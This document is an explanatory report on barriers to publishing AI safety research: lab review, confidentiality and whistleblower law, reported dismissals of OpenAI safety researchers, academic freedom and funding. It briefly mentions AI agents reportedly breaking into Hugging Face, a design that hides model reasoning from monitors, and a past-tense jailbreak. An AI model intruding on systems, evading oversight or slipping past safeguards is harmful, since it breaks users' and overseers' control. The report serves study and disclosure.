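The effort of writing a paper is an obstacle to publication at every lab. Colleagues may be able to use a result from a two-page memo, but outsiders would want another two months of experiments and checking before they trusted it. By then the team may have a new model to test, and two months is hard to justify for a small improvement on a known method. These reasons probably explain most of the safety research that labs leave unpublished, although nobody outside has the records to confirm it. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished, and a shortage of time could account for a lot of it.

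A lab can have a commercial motive to withhold safety research even when no reviewer has refused anything. A method that stops an AI agent from taking unauthorised actions appeals to business customers, so the company that invents it may prefer to keep it to itself. Makers of self-driving cars have been reluctant to share crash data partly because they see safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. When AI companies withhold safety methods, their rivals' models stay less safe than they could be, and outside researchers spend time and money rediscovering those methods.

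A prospective employee who asks about a team's projects from last year can learn more by also asking how many drafts the team submitted for review. If the team finished ten projects and submitted two papers, the reviewers may not be the main obstacle to publication, unless people held back the other eight because they expected the reviewers to refuse them.

### Hazardous findings and bad news

Some safety research is dangerous to publish in full. A study of whether chatbots will help someone make a biological weapon, for example, may contain the exact prompts that worked. Publication can't be undone, whereas a company that withholds a paper can release it later. Wasil and colleagues think this difference should count in decisions made under deep uncertainty.

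The risk that a dangerous finding gets published rises when several labs have it. Suppose ten labs each discover a dangerous technique and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 40%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is a reason for labs to consult one another before releasing such a result.

Biologists have faced these decisions for longer. In 2011 an American advisory board reviewed a paper that described how to make H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between mammals, and recommended removing critical details of the method. Leading researchers then agreed to pause similar experiments for a year while governments worked on safety standards. The journal *Science* eventually published the paper. In another case, scientists who had discovered a highly lethal nerve toxin left its genetic sequence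 out of their first publication but gave it to colleagues who could develop an antitoxin. In computer security, researchers often report a flaw privately to the software maker and publish once there is a fix.

These examples support delay and partial release much more than permanent silence. The people who recommended caution in the bird-flu case also had no product to protect, whereas a hazardous finding about an AI company's own model nearly always embarrasses the company. A reliable way to get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot is dangerous to print, and it also proves that the company's safeguards failed. A reviewer can reject the paper because it is dangerous and also want to avoid the embarrassment, perhaps without noticing that second motive. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* points out that after the 2011 Fukushima disaster some people asked whether even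 nuclear research should become less secretive, and it considers simply restricting publication undesirable.

The company can avoid much of the conflict by reporting that an attack exists, how often it works and which models it affects, while leaving out the wording. If reviewers refuse to release even the success rate, the danger of the attack usually doesn't explain their refusal well. The exception is an attack so simple that any description gives it away. For example, if putting a request in the past tense is enough to defeat the safeguards, readers may be able to reproduce the attack from the paper's title alone.

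Wasil and colleagues propose that each lab set up a review board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would have a deadline of perhaps two weeks and could recommend release, refusal or a modified version. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that members might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper that the company's leaders wanted to publish. If a safety paper made the lab look bad, members would more likely risk retaliation for recommending its release. The board could bring in outsiders, which might help, but a lab could also make the board's recommendations purely advisory.

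They also suggest a way to withhold a finding while keeping a record of it. The researchers write the paper, give it a secure time-stamp, and store it privately with a statement of why they are not releasing it. They publish it when another team reports something similar, or after a fixed period if nobody does. Robert Hooke did something similar in the 17th century, when he published his law of springs as an anagram to establish that he had found it first. The drawbacks are that the researchers may have to share the credit and somebody must decide which later findings are similar enough. The arrangement could also delay useful safety results, so the proposal includes an appeal for researchers who think publishing would do more good than harm. Its main advantage is that outsiders eventually see the paper together with the original reason for withholding it, and can judge whether the danger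 was real.

### Improving a paper's chances

An author is in the best position to negotiate before the study starts, when nobody has seen an unwelcome result. The medical-advice researcher could write a page setting out what she will measure, who will review the paper, how long they will have and on what grounds they may refuse it. She could ask her manager to agree that the paper will go to review whatever the result. A dated copy would help her if someone claimed that she had picked her questions to make the chatbot look bad. But a manager who would have reluctantly supported a finished paper may find it easier to stop a study that hasn't started.

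She could also split the work into two papers. The first would contain the questions, the grading instructions and the doctors' rate of agreement, and the second would contain the results for the company's chatbot. If the second paper gets stuck in review, other people can still use the method. But splitting makes it easier for the company to release the harmless first paper and forget about the second, so she should get a date for a decision on the second before she submits the first.

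A researcher could use open models, which anyone can download and run, to publish results without revealing anything about her employer's systems. This would avoid most trade-secret objections and let outsiders repeat the experiment, but as an employee she would still need permission. She would also learn little about the product patients use, because a 3% result from an open model is no evidence that the company's 1% figure is wrong.

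Outside co-authors make it harder for a paper to disappear quietly, because people beyond the company's control know it exists. They can also speak more freely about the subject. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who had written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly in October 2026 that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Working with lab staff had evidently not silenced them, although this does not show what the labs' reviewers would have allowed in a joint paper. An outsider who needs confidential access may have to sign an agreement that removes much of this freedom. Researchers should bring in outside co-authors openly and early. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers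 in dispute over AI risks*, 2026) is a reason to be careful about sending outsiders a draft after the lab has refused publication.

Suppose she does all this and the company still refuses the second paper, but offers to correct its published figure from 1% to 3%. Patients would get much of the benefit, but she would have no publication from a year's work. Before accepting, she should ask the company to release her 2,000 questions with the new figure, so that someone outside the company can repeat the test on the next version of the chatbot.

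## Speaking and sharing outside the review process

A researcher whose lab refuses to release a paper still knows the result. The researcher in the medical-advice study knows that 3% of the chatbot's answers were dangerous, and she will meet people at conferences who want to know that. Most of what researchers say about their work never goes through paper review. They post opinions, talk to friends at other organisations and occasionally report something to a government office.

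### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and protected disclosure

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee from sharing information the company has not made public. It would stop the researcher from emailing her 2,000 graded answers to a professor, even if her email praised the company. The duty normally continues after she leaves.

A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism that is true and reveals no confidential information. A former employee could break one by telling a podcast host that the company releases its models too quickly.

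A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger for which the law forbids retaliation. For example, an employee who assesses a model's risks might tell California's attorney general that the model is evading its developer's control in a way that could kill many people. The company cannot legally punish her for that report, even if it contains confidential information. But the protection depends on who receives the report, and she could lose her job for sending it to a journalist.

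Sharing an opinion is usually safer for a researcher than sharing data, because an opinion need not reveal anything confidential. But a private company in the United States can often dismiss someone for an opinion it dislikes, because the constitutional right to free speech restrains only the government. California bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, which probably helps someone who signs a petition for AI regulation more than someone who calls the chief executive reckless.

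Informal technical conversations are harder to judge because even a question can reveal confidential information. If a lab researcher asks an outsider how to monitor a model whose reasoning nobody can read, the outsider may guess that the lab has built one.

### Public dissent at Anthropic

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned after three years working on model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two people still at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote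 in a personal capacity that more senior employees at AI companies were more worried.

Anthropic had filed for a stock-market listing in June, so it had an obvious reason to want them to keep quiet, but both were still employees when Nolan wrote about their posts. This is decent evidence that senior safety staff at Anthropic can express alarming opinions in public, though the company might tolerate less from a new recruit.

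These posts are very weak evidence that an Anthropic employee may share internal data, such as test logs, with a friend at another organisation. Neither man's quoted remarks included an unpublished test result or a model design, and the hacking incidents Marks mentioned were already public. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan came closest to inside information, but a competitor could do little with it.

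OpenAI has also tolerated some public dissent. In July 2026, 394 of its employees signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter calling for ways to slow the development of the most advanced AI.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Korbak and Balesni worked on monitorability, or how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both had also helped investigate the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator on that investigation. Wang co-led work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

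The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals and said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It later said that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

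On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Each also posted an account of what the company had told them, and the reasons it gave differed.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation |
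| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details from what he did share |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, IT failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported her mistake within minutes |

More details came out in late October. OpenAI reportedly began its investigation after a September article about Astra, a new model whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible. The company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that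 some had used disappearing messages in chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

Greenblatt was an unusual recipient for an alleged leak, because OpenAI had already given him confidential access as a co-author of the METR and Redwood report. But permission to see the records of the Hugging Face incident would not necessarily cover the design of a new model. The researchers may well have thought of the chats as part of their jobs, while OpenAI saw at least some of them as leaks. Without the messages, an outsider can't tell who was right. The messages that disappeared may have included evidence that would have cleared the researchers.

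Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny that they were the source for the article about Astra. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the article had undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. They also mentioned rumours about a leaked board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

The largest dispute is over motive. According to ABC News, Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and said OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. All three had publicly called for a slower pace or raised safety concerns in September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). In an internal memo, OpenAI denied any retaliation and praised their work. OpenAI did not dismiss the hundreds of other employees who signed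 the July letter, so public concern about safety was not enough by itself to get someone fired. It could still have made the company less forgiving of these three.

OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken. Privacy or a continuing investigation might justify keeping the details from the public, but neither explains why Korbak got nothing in writing, if his account is correct. Colleagues who speak to outside evaluators every week now have to guess which conversations could get them fired. The three asked OpenAI to set clear rules for such work, and the company agreed with their recommendations, according to the memo. By 23 October, OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and had given no date for announcing the details.

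They also wrote in their letter that they feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to reduce METR's access. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company had not linked the dismissals to its communication with METR. METR declined to comment to NPR.

OpenAI had already fired a safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in similar circumstances in April 2024. About six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming memo with three outside researchers. He said he had removed the confidential information first. According to his account in Zvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027–2028, and he considered the dismissal retaliation for raising concerns. Balesni and Aschenbrenner both lost their jobs after removing what they thought was sensitive, so employees who decide alone what to remove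 risk dismissal if the company later disagrees.

### Criticism after leaving

Until 2024, many people who left OpenAI could not criticise it. In May that year, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the company's exit agreement in Vox (Piper 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*). The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation, according to a passage by Piper that the blogger Willison quoted. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left.

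The secrecy also meant that a job candidate who asked a former employee about OpenAI and heard no complaints could not tell whether the person was content or bound by the agreement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 18 May 2024 that the company was changing its exit documents. OpenAI then released most former staff from their promises not to criticise the company, except where the company had made the same promise to them. Some people who had signed before 2019 had to ask for their release. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged in July 2024 that its standard severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, and said Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

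People released from non-disparagement terms still have a duty of confidentiality. In June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories offered few details, which is roughly what one would expect from people bound by such agreements. The signatories also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects reports of illegal conduct, while many dangerous things an AI company could do were legal.

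### Who and what California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects some reports of danger even if the company has broken no other law.

It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer must have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It probably covers someone who tests whether new models can help with biological weapons, but not an economist at the same company or an academic collaborator.

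A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act, for example by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

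The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The company's model must create a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident or course of conduct. It must also do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
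- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 therefore does not protect an employee who sends data to an outside safety group. METR, Redwood and university laboratories are not among the permitted recipients, so an employee with strong evidence of a lethal danger could lose her protection by sending it to METR instead of the attorney general. If her company has hired METR, the contract may allow her to share some material, but only on terms the company has agreed to.

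Korbak and Balesni probably counted as covered employees, but the act would not have protected messages to Greenblatt. They would have a better case if they had reported a specific catastrophic danger to their managers and could show that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. In their letter, they mention raising safety concerns in general but do not describe such a report.

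Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. A report may not stay anonymous if only four people ran the experiment it describes.

The medical-advice result falls outside SB 53 because it involves none of the listed kinds of behaviour, even though bad advice from a chatbot could conceivably kill 50 people. California's older general whistleblower law may be more useful, since it covers all employees and protects reports to a government agency about suspected violations of the law. If the company kept advertising a 1% danger rate after learning of the 3% result, she might reasonably suspect it of deceiving consumers. She would need a lawyer to tell her whether the two figures conflict.

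### Federal and European protection

The United States does not appear to have a federal whistleblower law specific to AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but there is no sign that Congress has passed it. Existing federal laws prohibit companies from stopping employees who want to report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and they give employees of listed companies further protection when they report shareholder fraud. That protection will matter more as labs sell shares to the public. But building a dangerous model is not securities fraud unless the company has also misled its investors.

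Federal trade-secret law offers a more practical protection by letting employees disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official if their sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. This protection does not cover general worries about safety.

The European Union goes further in one respect. Since August 2026, its Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act through company or official channels. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities fail to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public. A disclosure to an outside safety group might qualify, but only under those conditions. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so it helps a researcher in Paris or Dublin much more than one in San Francisco. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London,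 where British law protects some reports of danger to health or safety even if nobody has committed an offence, but sets strict conditions for going to the press.

### What to do with a worrying result

Suppose a lab researcher has a result that she thinks the public needs, but the company will not release it. If people could be hurt within days, she should contact a lawyer immediately and take any other steps in the order the lawyer advises.

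1. Write down the result, the danger and the dates, and leave the record on company systems. If she forwards files to a private account, she may breach her contract before anyone else has read them.
2. Ask for the reasons for the refusal in writing, and whether the company would release the main figure without the method.
3. Consult an employment lawyer who has handled whistleblower cases. The company's lawyers represent the company. She should begin by describing the problem in general terms and let her own lawyer say what confidential material, if any, she may show. Nothing should leave the company before this conversation.
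4. Report the danger internally, in writing, to someone with the authority to fix it. The lawyer can help her to describe it in terms that match the law. "More than 50 people could die because the model evades our controls" is much more useful than "I am worried about safety", provided it is true.
5. If the company does not act, and the lawyer thinks that a law protects the report, take it to the attorney general or another suitable authority. The report should include only the material needed to explain the danger.
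6. Share data with an outside safety group only with written permission that names the recipient, the material and the means of communication. A manager's general encouragement is not enough. She should use an approved channel that keeps the messages.
7. If no legal route fits, consider what she can say without the data. She might state a general opinion in public, or leave and repeat the study from outside with new questions and an ordinary customer account. Her lawyer should check that plan too, because her duty of confidentiality will continue and her former employer may claim that she used its information to design the new study.

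## Using academic freedom at a university

A researcher who leaves a lab to repeat the medical-advice study might well do it at a university. If she again finds that 3% of the chatbot's answers are dangerous, no lawyer or communications department has to approve the paper, and if a journal rejects it, she can post it online immediately. But academic freedom protects her mainly from her own university, and much less from a funder who prefers another subject or a company that withdraws the model she is studying.

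### What academic freedom protects

In the United States, the 1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure treats tenure as the main way to protect freedom in research and publication. After a probationary period of at most seven years, a university should dismiss a professor only for adequate cause or in a genuine financial emergency. According to the AAUP, the professor should get the charges in writing and a hearing with an adviser of her choice. If possible, both a faculty committee and the governing board should consider the case.

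Professors may also speak as citizens. Under the AAUP's later interpretation, an opinion can justify dismissal only if it clearly shows that the professor is unfit for the job. A professor who calls a chief executive reckless is therefore much safer from dismissal than an employee of that chief executive who says the same thing.

Public universities in the United States must follow the Constitution, and in 1967 the Supreme Court called academic freedom "a special concern of the First Amendment". Staff at private universities depend more on their contracts for academic freedom.

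England relies on a statute instead of tenure, which its universities stopped offering to new staff in the late 1980s. The main duties of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 took effect in August 2025. Under the Act, academic staff may, within the law, question received wisdom and put forward controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their jobs, privileges or chances of promotion. This is a good defence for someone who has published an unwelcome result.

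Academic freedom also covers hazardous findings. A university ethics board checks whether a study could harm its participants but rarely asks whether readers could misuse the results. A professor who discovers a reliable way to bypass a chatbot's safeguards usually decides with her co-authors how much to publish, and they may never have faced such a decision.

### Professors, postdocs and doctoral students

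A tenured professor is free to start the medical-advice study, and if she can't get a grant, she can do a smaller version. With 500 questions, her two doctors would need 50 hours instead of 200. She would expect about 15 dangerous answers if the rate is 3% and 5 if it is the company's 1%, a difference still large enough to publish. Her salary continues if the study fails.

A postdoc is a researcher with a doctorate who works on a short contract, usually paid from a supervisor's grant. If the grant is for research on how image classifiers fail, the postdoc has to spend most of the week on that. A postdoc has a fair claim to the protection of the 1940 Statement, but a supervisor who dislikes a paper can let the contract run out instead of dismissing the postdoc. The AAUP's standards call for only three months' notice of non-renewal for a one-year appointment that ends during the academic year.

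Doctoral students depend even more on their supervisors, who often fund them, approve their thesis topics and write their references. The AAUP's 1970 comments extend academic freedom to teaching assistants, but that wording less clearly covers students paid entirely from research grants. A student with a personal fellowship has much more choice, because a new supervisor doesn't have to fund her.

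Postdocs and students may have less control over what they study than some lab employees. But they usually work for someone who wants them to publish, because a supervisor's reputation depends on the group's papers. An unflattering result about a company's chatbot is also unlikely to embarrass the supervisor.

Before joining a research group, a candidate can ask which grant would pay her, when it ends and what the group has promised the funder. She can also ask former members whether they ever published on a topic the grant didn't cover.

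### The price of directing a scientist

Universities usually pay less than companies, and economists have tried to explain why a scientist would accept this and how society might benefit. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein proposed a model in which a company buys control over what the scientist does, in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (2008).

Suppose a scientist can work on either a practical task or an alternative that interests her but does nothing for the project. The practical task succeeds with probability *p* and is then worth *V*. Neither she nor her employer knows which she will prefer until she has studied the problem. She will prefer the practical task with probability *α*.

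A university lets her choose and pays *R*, the least she would accept for work she likes. A company makes her do the practical task regardless. Doing the task she likes less costs her the equivalent of *z* dollars, and she faces that cost with probability 1 − *α*, so the company has to pay her *R* + (1 − *α*)*z*. The expected gains are:

- company: *pV* − *R* − (1 − *α*)*z*
- university: *αpV* − *R*

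Subtracting the second from the first leaves (1 − *α*)(*pV* − *z*). The company does better whenever *pV* > *z*.

The probability *α* drops out of this condition because directing the scientist changes nothing when she would have chosen the practical task anyway. When she would have chosen the alternative, the company gains *pV* by overruling her and pays *z* to do so.

Aghion and colleagues use example salaries of $100,000 at a university and $200,000 at a company. Suppose scientists prefer the practical task three times out of four. The extra $100,000 then compensates for a one-in-four chance of unwelcome work, so *z* is $400,000. The project has two stages, each with a 10% chance of success, and the finished product is worth $20 million.

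| | Late stage | Early stage |
|---|---|---|
| Value of success | $20 million | $1.8 million |
| Expected value if the scientist does the practical task (*pV*) | $2 million | $180,000 |
| Company's expected gain | $1.8 million | −$20,000 |
| University's expected gain | $1.4 million | $35,000 |

At the late stage, the company does $400,000 better than the university. Success at the early stage is worth only $1.8 million, because it just brings the chance to attempt the late stage. The company would therefore lose money on average at the early stage, while the university would still come out slightly ahead. A company that owned the idea from the beginning would drop it, but a university could start it and hand it over to a company after the first success.

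Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug worth $10 billion that needs ten successful stages. If the last nine have a one-in-a-thousand chance of all succeeding, success at the first is worth roughly $10 million. They suggest that a university may well be the better place to start, but this depends on the first stage's chance of success. If *z* is $400,000, directing researchers at the first stage still pays unless that stage has less than a 4% chance of success.

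The alternative work may also be useful. If it has a 2% chance of opening a new line of research worth $10 million, letting the scientist follow it is worth an expected $200,000, and directing the scientist pays only if *pV* exceeds $600,000. Aghion and colleagues argue that companies would neglect many of these new lines, because research so far from a product loses money at company wages.

Another version of the model covers companies that leave their scientists some freedom, such as Google, which reportedly gave certain employees a day a week for their own research. In this version, managers supervise more closely as the payoff approaches, so scientists have less freedom as a project nears completion. This resembles what happens when an AI lab moves researchers onto a product launch.

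The size of the pay gap is uncertain. Aghion and colleagues cite a study of biologists with several job offers, in which jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less, a much smaller gap than in the example. They think this figure understates the value of freedom, because some scientists would refuse any company job and so never compare the two kinds of offer.

### Where safety research may not fit the model

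The model assumes that a company gains from the most valuable research. But a study showing that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may help patients a great deal and still drive customers away from the company, so its managers would have a reason to steer the researcher away from it. In the model, late-stage work belongs in a company, but a test of a product that millions of people already use may be better done at a university.

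Limited access to models makes academic freedom less useful. Aghion and colleagues assume that a scientist who picks the practical task is equally likely to succeed at a university or a company. But a professor who wants to know how a lab's unreleased model behaves may have no chance of finding out, even though she is free to study the question.

The pay gap is also a poor measure of *z* in AI. Labs pay a lot partly because they compete for people who can build profitable models, and they would pay a lot even if no researcher minded taking instructions. A researcher who already wants to study what the lab needs gets the higher salary while giving up little freedom.

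Finally, universities set no deadlines for research. An academic group may take two years to win a grant, hire a student and finish a study. The delay matters little for a study of how neural networks represent facts, but a warning about a particular AI model may arrive after its developer has replaced it.

### Grant calls and federal money

The university scientist in the model chooses her own work, but real scientists need funding for theirs. A grant call names a subject, and applicants adjust their research questions to fit. If a call asks for ways to make medical AI more accurate, the professor might propose a training method and include her 2,000 questions as the way to test it. She would then have to spend most of the money on the training method.

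US federal research priorities shifted quickly in 2025. In April the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of academic computer science, said it would not support research to combat misinformation if the research could be used to infringe on protected speech. It cancelled more than a thousand grants that spring, though courts later restored some of them. In August an executive order gave political appointees a larger role in grant decisions and directed agencies to make grants easier to cancel when priorities changed. The White House also proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half for 2026, but Congress kept most of the money.

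These changes affected some kinds of safety research more than others. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in understanding, controlling and strengthening AI systems, so a professor who studies how models work internally may have an easier time than one who studies political falsehoods. The medical-advice project could be classed as either kind of research, so its author would be wise to write "accuracy of medical answers" in her application and avoid "health misinformation", although the experiment would be the same.

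Choosing a safer title is harmless, but researchers may also avoid subjects altogether. In an article that Techdirt republished in June 2026, Eric Welch and Timothy Johnson reported that American researchers described self-censorship under the new federal policies. Researchers who censor themselves would find it hard to bring a complaint about academic freedom, because the university has not forbidden anything.

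### What happens when federal money shrinks

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied earlier cuts in federal funding, using grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017 that covered about 18,000 people. They identified narrow fields in which federal funding fell suddenly by at least 40% and later recovered, then compared people in those fields with people in fields that had no such cut, both before and after it happened.

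After a cut, researchers' total funding fell by 14% and their publications by about 15%, or roughly one paper fewer each year for every 20 people in the data. The losses were mostly in basic research, where publications fell by 26%, and in papers that would have attracted many citations. A researcher's chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, though from only about 2 in 1,000 a year.

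Part of the explanation is that researchers found other funders. Private funding rose by 29% in fields where it was already common. A shortage of money can explain fewer papers but not more patents, so Babina and colleagues put more weight on the terms attached to private money. Companies often claim ownership of results, while federal grants generally leave researchers free to use and publish them. Of the patents that went to private companies, 40% went to the company that funded the research, compared with 1.6% expected by chance.

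The 15% drop in publications is less certain than the drop in basic research. When Babina and colleagues allowed for people in the same department or field being affected together, the drops in basic and highly cited papers remained statistically significant, but the overall drop did not. The papers they counted also came from PubMed, a biomedical database that covers little of computer science. The shift towards private money could be larger in AI, where companies are rich and already want to hire the same people.

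Computer science has had cuts of this size before. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million. One reason the government gave was that companies were spending more on university research.

### Company sponsorship

Suppose the chatbot's maker offers the professor $300,000 and the original questions behind its 1% figure. Her university will negotiate the contract, and she should read the publication clause herself before accepting. A clause that allows a short review but no veto might read:

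> The university will send the company each draft 30 days before submission. The company may ask the university to remove confidential information that the company supplied, and may delay submission by up to 60 more days to apply for a patent. The company has no other right to delay, change or prevent publication.

The phrase "that the company supplied" is essential because it prevents the company from keeping the 3% result out of the paper, while still letting it withhold its original questions. Babina and colleagues reproduce a contract between NYU Langone Health and an unnamed company that treats "all information regarding the Results" as the company's confidential information and requires the company's explicit approval before researchers disclose it. Under those terms, the company could block publication of the results even if it had only one day to review the paper.

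The professor should also settle with the company what she can publish about its confidential test. She could agree to withhold the questions but insist on the right to report how many answers her doctors considered dangerous. Otherwise the company might argue that the failure rate reveals something about the test.

A university's standard contract is a starting point for negotiating with a sponsor. The University of Maryland's template gives the sponsor notice of results within 60 days and a chance to negotiate a licence, and Harvard's gives the sponsor an option to negotiate a licence for inventions. These terms mainly concern who can use a discovery commercially, so they are compatible with publishing it. But contract officers told Babina and colleagues that companies typically push for stricter terms. One negotiation, between the University of Massachusetts in Boston and the furniture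 retailer Wayfair, took a year.

Even with a good publication clause, a sponsor still has plenty of influence over what researchers study next. A research programme at Virginia Tech told companies that becoming an affiliate was an excellent way "to direct the focus" of its research. A sponsor can also decline to renew a grant. If a $300,000 grant pays for two doctoral students and ends in their third year, the professor may hesitate to publish a result that could cost the students their funding.

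Students should ask separately about their theses, because a 90-day delay that is a nuisance for a paper could postpone graduation or the start of a job. The contract can let examiners read a confidential version of the thesis while the patent application is under way.

### The fundamental research exclusion

A publication veto can also cause legal trouble for American universities. US export rules restrict the transfer of certain technology abroad, and they treat sharing it with a foreign national in the US as an export to that person's home country. A professor may therefore need a government licence to explain controlled technology to a foreign doctoral student.

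The fundamental research exclusion exempts most university research from export controls. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics if the results are meant for publication, scientists ordinarily publish and share such results broadly, and the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. The principle goes back to a 1985 presidential directive, which made classification the proper way to keep federally funded fundamental research secret when necessary.

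A university can lose the exclusion by accepting a sponsor's right to refuse publication, even if the sponsor never uses that right. The rules allow a temporary review to protect patents or to check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied. The short clause above would fit within those limits, but the NYU Langone wording would be much riskier for a project that relied on the exclusion.

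If a project loses the exclusion, who on it needs a licence depends on the technology and the countries involved. A spreadsheet of graded medical answers is unlikely to require one, but research on software for breaking into computer networks might. The university's export-control office would have to decide before a foreign student joined, and a cautious office might keep the student out while it decided.

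A professor can cause the same problem by signing, without the university's knowledge, a confidentiality agreement that lets a company block her paper. She should send any such agreement to the university's contracts office before signing it.

The exclusion covers the results of research, but not everything that goes into it. If a company gives the group controlled technical information about an unreleased model, a foreign student may still need a licence to see it, even if everyone intends to publish the findings.

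### Dependence on company models

Many academic safety studies use companies' models. The terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get past safeguards, which some safety researchers need to do, and may also forbid using a model's answers to train a competing model. A researcher who wants to test safeguards should get written permission that names the account and the kind of test, so that an automated system doesn't close the account halfway through.

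OpenAI has chosen 14 individuals or teams, most of them from universities, for the first group in its Economic Research Exchange, and offers them support from its economists. It also has three professors working part-time as economists in residence and three doctoral candidates as visiting researchers. OpenAI describes the Exchange as "independent inquiry", but in its public description of these programmes it does not specify who approves publication. A professor in residence works for both OpenAI and her university, and academic freedom at the university does not release her from any confidentiality agreement with OpenAI.

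The release of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 showed how little control outside researchers have over a model they pay for. Anthropic had made Fable give weaker answers to some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling users. These included requests about training infrastructure and chip design, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

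That is a small share of all users' requests, but a group studying whether AI can speed up AI research might have sent little else. The group would have measured the weakened answers and concluded that Fable was less capable than it was. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "anti-science".

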